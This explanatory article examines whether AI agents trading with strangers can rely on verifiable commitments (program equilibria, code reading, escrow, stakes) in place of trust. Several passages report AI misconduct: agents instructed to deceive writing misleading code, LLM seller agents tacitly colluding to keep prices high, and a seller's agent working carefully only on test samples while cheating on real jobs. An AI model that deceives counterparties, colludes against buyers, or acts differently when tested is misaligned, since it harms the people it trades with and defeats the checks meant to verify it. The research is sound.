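# AI agents as trading partners: can verifiable commitments replace trust?

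## What trust does in a trade, and what it would mean to replace it

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that bargains, pays or takes other actions on someone's behalf. The person or firm it acts for is its principal, and the other side of a trade is its counterparty. In 2026 AI agents buy data, computing power and services over the internet without a person approving each purchase. On some marketplaces they also hire other agents, whose principals may be strangers to the buyer.

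People who trade with strangers usually need some trust, meaning that they rely on the other party's conduct when they can neither check nor punish it. The alternative is a verifiable commitment, a promise that the other side can confirm is binding before relying on it. Readable program code, deposits, cryptographic proofs, reputation records, audits and courts all offer such commitments. Whether they can replace trust depends on what trust does in a trade.

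### Where a trade needs trust

Few trades happen all at once, so whoever pays or delivers first depends on the other side to follow through. Even in an on-the-spot swap, the buyer has to rely on the seller about quality, because the seller usually knows more about the goods than the buyer can learn by inspecting them. The economist Kenneth Arrow wrote in 1972 that "virtually every commercial transaction has within itself an element of trust", especially one that takes time. Heim quotes this line in a master's thesis, along with Arrow's next claim that a lack of mutual confidence may explain much of the world's economic backwardness. Arrow returned to the point in a 2006 article, which the trade publication Future of Sourcing draws on. If sellers can often exploit what buyers don't know, and buyers are aware of this, there may be no market at all.

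A written contract helps less than one might expect. Macaulay (1963), in *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, describes an auto parts manufacturer whose engineers had several times committed the company to buy expensive machines. They specified the type of machine and how the supplier should build it but forgot to require any particular result, so a supplier could have met the terms of the order with a useless machine.

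That order was an incomplete contract, one that does not say what is owed in every situation, or says it in terms nobody can check. It would have allowed the useless machine because of a contract gap, a situation in which the written terms allow conduct that the parties would have ruled out if they had foreseen it or been able to check it. Economists have a formal theory of why such gaps persist, but the engineers' oversight shows how ordinary they are.

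### A job worth $1,000

Suppose a buyer's agent hires a seller's agent it doesn't know to clean a dataset for $1,000. The job includes removing duplicate records and correcting wrong entries. Careful work costs the seller $600 and is worth $1,400 to the buyer. Careless work costs the seller $100 and is worth $200 to the buyer. "Buyer" and "seller" here each mean a principal together with its agent.

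If the seller works carefully, each side gains $400, for a joint gain of $800. But suppose the buyer pays in advance. The seller keeps the $1,000 either way, and earns $400 if it is careful or $900 if it is careless. If it is careless, the buyer loses $800, having paid $1,000 for a file worth $200. Carelessness here is a defection, which means breaking or exploiting an arrangement for private gain in a way that harms the other side. A wary buyer expects this and doesn't trade, so the $800 joint gain is lost.

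Haggling does not help. Carelessness saves the seller $500 at any prepaid price, so the most the two could rescue is an openly careless job at a price between $100 and $200, with a joint gain of $100. Paying afterwards only turns the danger round, since a buyer who already holds a $1,400 file can keep the $1,000 as well. If each side must choose before it sees what the other has done, the possible results look like this:

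| | Seller works carefully | Seller works carelessly |
|---|---|---|
| **Buyer pays** | buyer +$400, seller +$400 | buyer −$800, seller +$900 |
| **Buyer withholds payment** | buyer +$1,400, seller −$600 | buyer +$200, seller −$100 |

Game theorists call this pattern a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but when both defect, both end up worse off than if neither had. Mutual defection, the bottom right cell, is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only outcome where neither side can gain by changing its own choice alone. A seller that expects that outcome will turn the job down, so again there is no trade.

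### How firms have managed

Firms have always faced temptations like these. Macaulay, a law professor at the University of Wisconsin, studied how they coped, drawing on interviews with 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies and six law firms. Macaulay warned that the sample could well be biased, because almost all the companies had plants in Wisconsin and many made machinery.

Large and unusual deals got thorough contracts. The sale of the Empire State Building for $65 million took more than 100 attorneys and 400 pages. For routine orders, the buyer's purchase order carried one set of small print and the seller's acknowledgment carried another, and ten of the twelve purchasing agents said the two often conflicted. Usually both firms filed the papers and went ahead. One large packaging manufacturer checked samples of its orders from 1953 to 1956 and found that between 59.5% and 75%,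 depending on the year, had produced no agreed terms or no binding contract. It was printing its customers' designs on material it could not salvage if an order fell through.

Even businesses with a good contract often didn't use it in a dispute. Under the law, a buyer who cancels an order owes the seller's expenses so far plus the lost profit. All ten purchasing agents whom Macaulay asked about cancellation expected to cancel freely and to pay only for major costs such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople said they often had to accept this. None of the purchasing agents or sales managers had been through a trial over a contract. In the federal district courts, only 2,779 of the 58,293 civil actions in fiscal year 1961, less than 5%, involved private contracts.

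Klein (2013), in *ContractsProf Blog Symposium on Stuart Macaulay*, points out that economists now treat the article as a foundation for studying business relationships that depend on more than their written terms. Klein quotes the economist Oliver Williamson's 1985 reading of it, that parties settle disputes and ambiguities more often by "private ordering", meaning their own arrangements, than in court.

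Macaulay explains what firms relied on where contracts did not help. Most industrial goods are standard enough for the buyer to test on arrival, and the customs of a trade fill in what the wording leaves out. Businessmen also widely accepted that they should keep their commitments and stand behind their products. Salesmen disliked facing angry customers and put pressure on the factory, where workers who caused too many defaults lost their jobs. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for five to 25 years. Both firms wanted more business, from each other and from anyone else who might hear the gossip. Some buyers sent report cards to their suppliers' top management. In the data-cleaning job, a seller who saves $500 by being careless ends up worse off if it loses two later jobs at $400 each.

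Some of the businessmen thought detailed contracts were harmful. They said that a partner who insists on one signals distrust and then gets only what the contract requires. The economist Fred Hirsch later argued more broadly that markets erode morals that predate them.

### Is it trust or arithmetic?

Williamson came to think that very little of this should be called trust, and argued so in *Calculativeness, Trust, and Economic Organization* (1993). In one of the paper's best-known cases, a shipowner needed money to pay an Amsterdam shipyard for repairs. The shipowner telephoned Hambros, a merchant bank in London, and the manager of its Norwegian department lent £200,000 without a contract or paperwork.

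The sociologist James Coleman had used this story as a clear instance of trust, but he also explained it as a bet, which a rational person takes when the odds of winning are better than the ratio of the possible loss to the possible gain. In the data-cleaning job, a buyer who pays in advance stands to lose $800 or gain $400, so prepayment makes sense only if the buyer thinks the odds of careful work are better than two to one, or a chance above two-thirds.

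Williamson refined the calculation but did not call it trust. In his account, the bank lent because it knew the shipowner better than other lenders did and had the best prospect of future business. He argued that calling this trust as well is "redundant at best and can be misleading". He kept the term for personal relations, where people do not monitor each other and are inclined to forgive.

Cohen (2014), in *Genuine, non-calculative trust with calculative antecedents*, accepts much of this but separates the reasons for trusting from the trust itself. A firm may decide by calculation to rely on another firm's word. It then relies on the other firm's commitment, and the moral obligation that comes with it, rather than on the odds that the other firm will deliver. If it demands an enforceable contract, it has stopped trusting on that point. Cohen admits that an observer could not tell a firm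 that trusts from one that is betting on the odds, since both go ahead without a contract.

The disagreement has practical consequences for machines. If Williamson is right, a buyer's agent needs only more evidence about the seller or a penalty that changes the seller's calculation. If traders kept their word partly out of a sense of obligation, a market of agents without one will lack something that calculation may not supply. Macaulay's interviews cannot settle the question, because the businessmen had norms, friendships and repeat orders all at once, and nobody removed one to see what would happen. Trade between software agents that don't know each other comes close to that experiment.

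### Agents already trade, in small change

The most widely used payment system built for agents is x402, a protocol that the crypto exchange Coinbase introduced in May 2025. A program requests something from a web server, such as live data, and the server responds with a price. The program then repeats the request with a signed authorization to pay. An intermediary checks the authorization and records the transfer on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. Nearly all payments are in USDC, a digital token pegged to the dollar.

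The signature in that exchange is a digital signature, a number that a program computes from a message and a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key to confirm that someone with the secret key approved exactly that message. Engineers often combine it with a hash, a short fingerprint of a file. Any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and in practice nobody can construct a second file with the same one. In the data-cleaning job, a signed hash would prove that someone had used the seller's key to approve this exact file, but not that the cleaning was careful.

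Grigera Naón (2026), in *AI agents are on a shopping spree*, reports figures from the analysis firm Chainalysis for x402 payments on Base, a blockchain that Coinbase incubated. The running total grew from roughly 1,500 payments in the middle of 2025 to more than 138 million by the third quarter of 2026. More than 87% of the payments were for less than 10 cents.

However, Ling, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* that payment counts cannot measure adoption, because an interested party can manufacture them. In *Who's Actually Paying?*, a September analysis for the blockchain intelligence firm TRM Labs, Hodge (2026) found about $52.7 million in 198.9 million settlements on three blockchains since May 2025. Removing addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers left $25.62 million. Between 0.6% and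 7.5% of this, or very roughly $150,000 to $1.9 million, looked like spending by agents rather than ordinary scripts. Hodge acknowledges that the test may be too strict, since it classifies a simple agent as a script if the agent keeps paying one service the same price.

Visa's *Agentic payments from the ground up* puts x402 at about $15.0 million over 109.6 million transactions after adjustment. It also reports that the Machine Payments Protocol, which the payment firms Stripe and Tempo built with contributions from Visa, settled about $25,000 in the first few weeks after its launch in mid-March 2026. Mastercard (2026) launched Agent Pay for Machines on June 10 with more than 30 partners. The service gives each agent a credential, enforces the spending limits that an organization sets, and guarantees settlement. Mastercard's announcement describes the market it expects but gives no volumes.

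Some marketplaces let agents hire each other for jobs, which goes further than paying for a data feed. The Block's *OKX AI unveils marketplace for agents to find work and get paid* (2026) describes one that the crypto exchange OKX opened at the end of June, where agents post tasks, choose another agent and pay only when the results arrive. It opened after a closed trial with 50 early service providers, according to The Paypers' *OKX launches marketplace for AI agents to transact*. The best available total for such work comes from ASPERN, a little-known tracking site. In late 2026 its *Agent-rail traffic, day by day* showed 413,569 agent-to-agent jobs on Base and about $1.0 million settled between agents in all. If the two totals cover the same work, the average is about $2.40 a job.

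A buyer needs little trust when a job costs ten cents, because if the work is bad it loses only ten cents and can go elsewhere. The difficulty begins with jobs nearer to $1,000. Paying on delivery doesn't solve it, because someone must still decide whether the delivered file was prepared carefully.

### What changes when the traders are software

Much of what kept Macaulay's businessmen honest, such as a salesman's dread of an angry telephone call or a factory worker's fear of dismissal, has no obvious counterpart among AI agents. An agent may feel neither shame nor fear of punishment. It may still follow human norms sometimes, because language models learn from human writing, but only experiments can show how often. If an agent's record goes bad, its principal can delete it and start another under a new name within minutes.

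The principal can feel shame and can end up in court, but only if somebody can identify it, which is often hard at present. Hodge notes that public registries let people declare that they own an agent's address, but the declaration is voluntary, nobody verifies it, and most participants do not make one. No human approves the individual payments either, so a safeguard that relies on a person pausing over a purchase cannot work.

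Speed takes away another old remedy, settling problems by talking. One of Macaulay's purchasing agents dealt with problems by telephoning the other man, but fast AI agents may make a thousand more deals before that call takes place. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, expect agents to trade faster than people can supervise and to move towards "high-frequency negotiation", by analogy with the automated share trading that many blame for the sudden market crash of 2010. Since such systems can make thousands of decisions in an instant, the safeguards have to be in place beforehand.

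Agents' speed might also help them leave fewer gaps in their contracts. The businessmen Macaulay interviewed resented detailed contracts partly because exchanging letters about remote contingencies caused delays. Two agents could work through hundreds of contingencies in seconds.

A careless clerk is only one person, but a flaw in an agent is present in every copy of it, so a counterparty that finds the flaw can exploit all the copies at once. However, a buyer could try out a copy of the agent before doing business, which was never possible with a human merchant, or could read its program, if the seller were willing to show it.

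How far can checking replace trust when traders can inspect programs, lock up money and prove some facts mathematically? And what happens in the parts of a trade that nobody can check, where the seller's agent can gain $500 by being careless and may have nothing of its own to hold it back?

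## Agents that read each other's code before they deal

A program's code determines what it will do, so a counterparty that reads the code can, in principle, predict its actions. In the 1980s, game theorists began to study what happens when two programs can read each other before they act. Such programs can cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma played only once, even with no reputation to protect and no court to enforce an agreement.

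The textbook version of the game has simpler payoffs than the data-cleaning job:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 5 |
| **A defects** | A 5, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

As in the data-cleaning job, each side does better by defecting, so both defect and earn 1.

### Exact copies

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) has each player submit a program instead of choosing an action directly. Each program receives the other's text and then returns an action, "cooperate" or "defect". Tennenholtz's one-line example cooperates if the other program's text is the same as its own and defects otherwise.

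Suppose both owners submit this program. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each owner earns 3. If A's owner submits anything else, the comparison fails and B's program defects, so A earns 1 at best, by defecting too. The same holds for B's owner, so neither gains by switching. Two programs that read each other's code and give neither owner a reason to switch are called a program equilibrium. A can't defect while B cooperates, as it could in the ordinary game, because A can defect only by submitting different code, and B's program checks that code before it acts.

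The weakness is that the comparison covers every character. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment makes the comparison fail, even though comments have no effect on what a program does. Two firms that independently wrote equivalent programs would never cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) compares a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. An owner could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to choose them in advance.

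### Cooperation by proof

A more flexible program would respond to what the other program does, however its author wrote it. It could look for a mathematical proof of what the other program will do. Logicians can translate statements about programs into statements about whole numbers and then prove them from standard axioms.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study a program called DUPOC, short for "defect unless proof of cooperation". It checks whether any string of up to k characters is a valid proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds a proof and defects otherwise. Provided the axioms used in the proofs are sound, no opponent can exploit DUPOC, because it cooperates only when the other program will too. Barasz and colleagues had earlier analysed a version without the length limit, which they called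 FairBot.

DUPOC cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because it finds a short proof that the program will do so. It defects against one that always defects, because there is no such proof to find. When two DUPOCs meet, both cooperate if k is large enough. This is less obvious, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Each proof seems to need the other one first, and an endless chain of proofs about proofs won't fit into k characters. When Critch and colleagues put the puzzle to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty, around 95% expected both searches to fail and both programs to defect.

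A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 explains why both programs cooperate. Suppose a formal system can prove the statement "if C has a proof, then C is true". Löb showed that the system can then prove C itself. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. If C has a short enough proof, each program will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. The system can prove this implication from the programs' code, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove C.

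The theorem avoids the endless chain by using a sentence that refers to itself:

1. Let S be the sentence "if S has a proof, then both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose S has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that S has one. Combining this with S itself gives a proof that both programs cooperate.
3. If there is a proof that both programs cooperate, each program finds it and does so.
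4. Steps 2 and 3 show that if S has a proof, both programs cooperate. That is what S states, so S now has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

A real program can't search forever, so the proof has to fit within the limit of k characters. The bounded form of Löb's theorem guarantees that it does once k is large enough. Two DUPOCs are also in program equilibrium. Nobody can exploit DUPOC, so an owner who replaces one of them can never earn the 5 points for defecting against a cooperator. Unlike programs that cooperate only with exact copies of themselves, proof-searching programs can cooperate even if their authors used different programming languages.

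The default action matters a great deal. Two CUPODs ("cooperate unless proof of defection") defect against each other, even though cooperating by default looks friendlier. This follows from the same argument, with "defect" in place of "cooperate". When DUPOC meets CUPOD, DUPOC defects and scores 5, while CUPOD cooperates and scores 0.

Critch and colleagues had only conjectured that last result. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues proved it for one formal system in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026). Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere turns DUPOC into CUPOD, and every valid proof into another of the same length. The two programs must therefore act in opposite ways when they meet, and it is DUPOC that defects and CUPOD that cooperates.

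Barasz and colleagues regard it as a flaw that FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates, since it could have earned 5 points instead of 3 by defecting. Their alternative, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with itself and with FairBot, but it exploits programs that always cooperate.

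The time needed to try strings in alphabetical order grows exponentially with the length of the proof, so nobody could use DUPOC as written. Critch and colleagues reply that the search can begin with likely candidates. If the first string is the proof that two DUPOCs cooperate, both programs finish in a tiny fraction of a second. In a market, a seller might attach a proof to its program so that the buyer's program only has to check it. But DUPOC would still defect against an honest agent whose code was too tangled for anyone to prove that it cooperates, just as it would against a cheat.

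The main alternative to proving what the other program will do is to run it and see. If both programs do this naively, neither ever finishes, because A runs B, which runs A, and so on. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) ends the loop with a program that cooperates outright with some small probability and otherwise does whatever the other program does against it. If the probability is 5%, two such programs stop after about 20 levels of simulation on average. The program at the last level cooperates, and all the others copy it.

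Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. A program that always defects can exploit the 5% chance, but it averages only 1.2 points, while one that cooperates gets 3. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) adds that a program that simulates its opponent responds the same way to any two programs that act alike, so an extra comment in the opponent's code doesn't change the response.

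### When each side sees only part of the code

Few firms would show a stranger everything, so Duclaux and colleagues studied partial visibility. They took eight programs, including DUPOC, CUPOD and several that simulate their opponents, and worked out the outcome of every pairing. They then formalized the theory in Lean, software that checks every step of a proof. AI agents wrote most of the roughly 159,000 lines, and the work took about two months. The outcomes of a few pairings depend on an unsolved problem about how long certain proofs must be, so the researchers repeated their analysis for both possible answers.

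With full visibility, the eight programs have some equilibria in which everyone cooperates and others in which everyone defects. To see which kind would emerge, Duclaux and colleagues simulated populations in which the more successful programs spread. Every population ended in full cooperation under one answer to the unsolved problem, and 95.9% did under the other.

They then gave each program only a signal about which of the eight it was facing. A program would cooperate if the signal made it likely enough that the opponent was one it would cooperate with, and a caution setting determined how likely was enough. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removed.

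With caution at 80%, mutual defection was the only equilibrium outcome when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 50%, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, while programs that demanded certainty needed full transparency. Under the other answer to the unsolved problem, high transparency still brought full cooperation, but there was no single sharp threshold. The exact numbers depend on which eight programs were chosen and don't carry over to a real market. More transparency generally sustains more cooperation because each program has a better chance of detecting a cheat.

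Duclaux and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on those eight programs. If each owner can always swap in a program that looks the same to the other side but acts differently, reading code achieves nothing, and the only stable outcomes are those of the original game.

A buyer who tests a copy of the seller's agent before hiring it can still be cheated. Even if the copy cleans 100 sample files carefully, the seller can have the agent clean all the other files carelessly. The tests deter cheating only if the agent cannot tell a real job from a test.

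### Language models as readers

People have found it very hard to write programs that can analyse any code an opponent submits. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, recalls a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's source code. The top three finishers ignored the code and played randomly. Language models can read unfamiliar code much as a programmer does, without a formal proof.

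Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The model read each program and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against a partner that always cooperated. In one version of the test, the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string, so that a model could not simply recognize a famous strategy. These are the results for some of the models when they reasoned step by step:

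| Model | Original code | All names scrambled |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 65.6% |

Newer models have since superseded all of these, so the figures are weak evidence of how well the best current models would do. The test was also fairly easy, because nobody had written the 239 programs to fool a reader, as a dishonest seller might. A buyer who pays in advance for the data-cleaning job needs the chance of careful work to be above two-thirds, and 88% accuracy on this test may not be enough to establish that when the seller is dishonest.

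Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's second experiment did include deception. Agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese open-weight model, wrote programs to play the Prisoner's Dilemma against each other. Each of the ten runs had ten rounds, and in each round both agents wrote a program and the two programs played ten moves. Before writing a new program, an agent could read its opponent's previous one. The researchers told some agents only to maximize their score, others to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped.

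The deceptive agents tried to exploit others most often, and only they regularly wrote code designed to mislead, yet they did not score much better than their opponents. The cooperative agents lost a few points to the other two kinds. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate which kinds would spread, a population could settle on either cooperation or deception. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, the agents that simply maximized their score took over.

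However, reading code may not explain much of these results. The programs analysed their opponents' code most in the first round and much less after that. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents moved towards simple variants of tit for tat. These strategies respond to the opponent's past moves, so they have nothing to respond to when strangers trade only once.

Glass replaced code with strategies written in plain English. In his game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money and either splits it equally with the other player or keeps it all. A strategy can make this decision depend on the text of the other player's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6 read both texts and decided what the dictator would do. Glass entered nine strategies, and each played both roles against every strategy, including itself.

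The winner, "Mirror", shares if and only if the other player would share with it. It scored 59.1, compared with 48.1 for always sharing and 40.4 for always taking, which came last. Two other models judged the same 81 decisions and agreed with Claude Opus 4.6 on 97.5% and 96.3% of them.

When Mirror meets Mirror, the circularity that puzzled Critch's audiences returns, but no theorem resolves it. The text is consistent with both agents sharing and with both taking. Claude chose sharing because it read the strategy as cooperative in spirit. That is probably what its author meant, but the outcome now depends on how a particular model tends to interpret such texts.

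Strategies meant to reward cooperation and punish defection can also punish each other over small differences in what counts as fair. One of Glass's strategies punishes players who are generous to exploiters, another punishes anyone who would take from an unconditionally generous player, and these two punish each other. Universal selfishness is also still an equilibrium, because if everyone else always takes, no strategy does better than taking too.

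### Lopsided bargains and cartels

Programs that read each other can also sustain very unequal bargains. Tennenholtz proved that they can sustain any feasible result that gives each side at least what it can secure on its own. In the textbook game, each side can secure 1 point by defecting. Suppose both owners submit the same program, which has A always cooperate and B cooperate 40% of the time, but defects against any other program. A averages 1.2 points and B 4.2. This is also a program equilibrium, because A would get at most 1 point by submitting a different program.

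The theorem does not determine which equilibrium two strangers will reach, so each has a reason to commit first. Suppose two owners can share $100 if they agree on a split, and otherwise get nothing. If A's owner submits a program that accepts no less than $99, and B's owner reads it before responding, B's owner can only choose between $1 and $0. In the data-cleaning job, a seller's agent programmed to reject any price below $1,390 would leave the buyer with $10 of the $800 joint gain.

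The buyer could protect itself by committing first to reject such offers. But if both sides commit to greedy demands, they make no deal and lose the whole gain. An agent that stays flexible exposes the worst price it will accept to anyone who reads its code.

In other cases, the programs cooperate at a third party's expense. Two competing sellers, for example, can cooperate by keeping prices high instead of undercutting each other. The working paper *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* notes that "match the competitor" clauses can have this effect. If every seller promises to match any lower price, no seller gains customers by cutting prices, and charging the monopoly price becomes each seller's best strategy.

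Language models can arrive at high prices without reading each other's code. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, had four AI sellers set prices over 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each mix of models. The sellers could not communicate, but they saw recent prices and their own sales and profits. Their instructions were to maximize long-run profit and did not mention coordination. Each unit cost $1.00 to supply. The competitive price was about $1.33, and a monopolist would have charged about $2.05.

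Lee found that four sellers all running Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit available to a cartel. The share was 72% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 24% for DeepSeek's Flash model. Four copies of GPT-5 nano captured none, but buyers did not benefit, because prices drifted above what a monopolist would charge. Among markets with mixed models, only those with four different models were significantly less collusive than the average single-model market. Lee used each company's cheapest model with reasoning at its lowest setting, so stronger models might behave differently.

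*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) argues that collusion breaks down more easily when some agents are less patient than others. In Lee's market, a seller that cut its price to $1.50 while the others stayed at the monopoly price would raise its profit for that round by about 70%, which tempts any seller that cares little about later rounds. If the sellers could read each other's code, the others could respond in the same round, and undercutting would not raise the seller's profit even for that round. Transparency that helps two traders trust each other could therefore also help a cartel, and competition authorities may have reason to keep rivals from reading some of each other's code.

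### A language model is not a short program

Reading code works best when the code is short, but an AI agent's decisions come from a language model with billions of numerical weights. Nobody knows how to prove from those weights that the agent will clean a dataset carefully. Duclaux and colleagues acknowledge the gap between their toy programs and such models, and hope research into the models' inner workings will help close it. A plain-language strategy is much easier to read, but a buyer who reads a seller's published strategy cannot tell whether the seller's agent will follow it. Glass's players could not depart from their strategies because a neutral judge applied each text as written.

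The language model can get around this by writing a short program that makes the decision in its place, as the agents did in Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's experiments. The buyer would still need cryptographic proof that the code it reads is the code that runs.

Even with that proof, the program can only commit to actions that it controls. A program can cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma by returning one word, but the data-cleaning job takes hours of checking records and making judgments that no short program can make. A short program could, however, hold the buyer's $1,000 and pay it out on a condition that both sides have read in advance.

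## Escrow, deposits and contracts that execute themselves

A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that holds assets and transfers them automatically when set conditions are met. In the data-cleaning job, the buyer can put its $1,000 into the contract before the seller starts work. The contract then provides escrow, holding the money until both sides have done what they agreed. Traditionally, a bank or lawyer provided this service.

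With the money in escrow, the seller can't take it and disappear, and the buyer can't simply refuse to pay. But the program can't distinguish careful work from careless work, so someone has to assess the work and enter the result.

### One job from funding to payout

Crapis, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ERC-8183*, set out a draft standard for such jobs on Ethereum, a widely used blockchain for smart contracts. Besides the buyer and the seller, each job has an evaluator, meaning whoever or whatever decides whether the work meets the contract and so whether the program releases the money. The data-cleaning job would run like this:

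1. The buyer creates the job with a description, a deadline and a named evaluator. It can name the seller immediately or take bids first.
2. The two sides settle on a price, and the buyer funds the job. The program takes $1,000 from the buyer's account, and from then on the buyer can't withdraw it alone.
3. The seller cleans the dataset and submits a reference to the result, such as a hash of the file. The file itself stays off the ledger.
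4. The evaluator accepts or rejects the work. If it accepts, the program pays the seller, less any fees. If it rejects, the program returns the $1,000 to the buyer.
5. If the deadline passes without a decision, anyone can trigger a refund to the buyer.

Under the last rule, the seller loses the fee if the evaluator doesn't respond, even after delivering good work on time. The standard also lets the buyer act as its own evaluator, but escrow protects the seller only if the evaluator is independent of the buyer. Otherwise the buyer can receive the $1,400 file, wait until the deadline and take back its $1,000, which is the same danger the seller faces with payment on delivery.

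Both sides can read the program before they commit to it, but the sample code in the standard lets an administrator replace the program later. The administrator can also raise the platform and evaluator fees to a combined 100% of the payment, and the program applies whatever rate is in force when the evaluator accepts the work. A seller could start work when the fees were 2% and end up with nothing. Anyone who deploys the code can remove these powers, but a careful seller would have to check whether they had been removed.

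### Paying with x402

For simpler purchases, an agent can pay on the spot with x402. *x402 Specification v2* lists six checks that the intermediary, known as the facilitator, makes on the buyer's authorization:

- the signature is valid
- the buyer has enough money
- the amount covers the price
- the authorization is within its time limits
- its terms match what the seller asked for
- a simulated transfer succeeds

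Each authorization also contains a random number that works only once, so nobody can use the authorization to charge the buyer twice. These measures protect the payment but don't ensure that the seller delivers anything useful.

Coinbase tells developers that payments in the two most common modes are irreversible, so buyers must choose carefully whom they pay. It recommends spending limits and warns that a listing in its directory of paid services is not an endorsement of what the service returns. According to the x402 Foundation's *Payment Schemes*, one mode charges a fixed price, while in the other the buyer authorizes a maximum and the seller charges for actual use. A buyer who authorizes $5 but uses only $3 worth of the service therefore relies on the seller not to report $5 of use.

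*Scheme: authCapture* describes a newer mode in which the buyer's money can go into escrow until an authorized party pays the seller or returns it to the buyer. That party can be the facilitator or a smart contract, and it needs some basis for deciding, just as an evaluator does. The developer A1igator (2026) proposed the mode in March in *Add authCapture scheme specification*, and the project adopted it on May 13.

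Many agents may end up with whatever protection x402 provides by default. On July 14, the Linux Foundation (2026) launched the body that now governs the protocol. Its 40 members at launch included Visa, Mastercard, Google and Amazon Web Services. x402 can work alongside the job standard. A buyer's agent signs its instruction to fund the job, and a facilitator submits it to the ledger, so the agent needs only a key and some money.

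### How large a deposit has to be

With escrow alone, the seller risks only its fee. A stake, a deposit that a party forfeits if found to have misbehaved, increases what the seller can lose. The core of the draft standard does not require sellers to post a stake, but an optional add-on program could collect one.

Suppose the seller puts up a stake of B dollars, and the evaluator catches careless work with probability p. If it does, the seller loses both the $1,000 fee and the stake. Suppose also that the evaluator always accepts careful work. The seller's expected gains are then:

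- Careful work: 1,000 − 600 = $400
- Careless work: 1,000 − 100 − p(1,000 + B) = 900 − p(1,000 + B)

Care pays when the expected penalty is at least as large as the $500 that carelessness saves:

p(1,000 + B) ≥ 500

| Chance of catching careless work | Smallest stake that makes care pay |
|---|---|
| 50% | none |
| 25% | $1,000 |
| 10% | $4,000 |
| 1% | $49,000 |
| 0% | no stake is large enough |

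This works as long as the seller cares about money, even if it has no moral motive. Losing future customers would add to the penalty if the seller's record followed it. A large penalty can make up for a low chance of detection, but if that chance is zero, the penalty never applies.

Real evaluators also reject good work by mistake. If they do so with probability q, and the seller again loses both fee and stake, the condition becomes:

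(p − q)(1,000 + B) ≥ 500

If the evaluator rejects 30% of careless work (p) and no careful work, a stake of about $667 is enough. If it also rejects 5% of careful work (q), the stake has to be $1,000, and the careful seller's expected gain falls from $400 to $300. A careful seller will take the job only if its expected gain is positive, so q(1,000 + B) must be less than 400, where B is the stake in dollars. At a price of $1,000, a stake can deter careless work and still leave the careful seller with a gain only if the evaluator rejects careless work more than 2.25 times as often as careful work.

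An evaluator that catches 1% of careless work and wrongly rejects 0.5% of careful work falls short of that. The stake would have to be $99,000, and a careful seller would lose an average of $500 to false rejections, which is more than it earns from the job. The buyer could offer a fee above $1,100 to cover this loss, but the buyer would then be paying the seller for the evaluator's mistakes.

Large stakes are also expensive to lock up. If money costs the seller 10% a year, a $1,000 stake costs about $8 for 30 days, while a $49,000 stake costs about $403, more than the $400 gain. Careful and careless sellers pay the same financing cost, so it doesn't encourage care. It does drive sellers away, starting with those who have little capital.

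If a forfeited stake goes to the buyer, the buyer profits from a rejection and has a reason to influence the evaluator. Destroying the stake, or giving it to someone uninvolved, removes that reason.

Better checking often costs less than a larger stake. Suppose careless cleaning leaves errors in 5% of the records and careful cleaning leaves them in 0.5%. An evaluator who inspects 20 random records and rejects the file if any are wrong will catch careless work about 64% of the time and reject careful work about 10% of the time. That difference is large enough for the fee alone to make care worthwhile, provided the evaluator can recognize a wrong record.

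### The program depends on its evaluator

A smart contract can check facts already on the ledger, such as whether an account has made a payment. It can also check some facts by calculation. For example, a program acting as evaluator could confirm that the cleaned file contains no duplicate records, if it could read the file. It couldn't confirm that a customer lives at a corrected street address, because that fact is outside both the file and the ledger.

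Crapis and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious evaluator can accept or reject work arbitrarily. Their standard has no procedure for disputes, so the evaluator's decision is final. They recommend reputation or staking for valuable jobs. Their sample code also gives the evaluator an incentive to accept bad work, because it pays the evaluator's fee only if the work is accepted.

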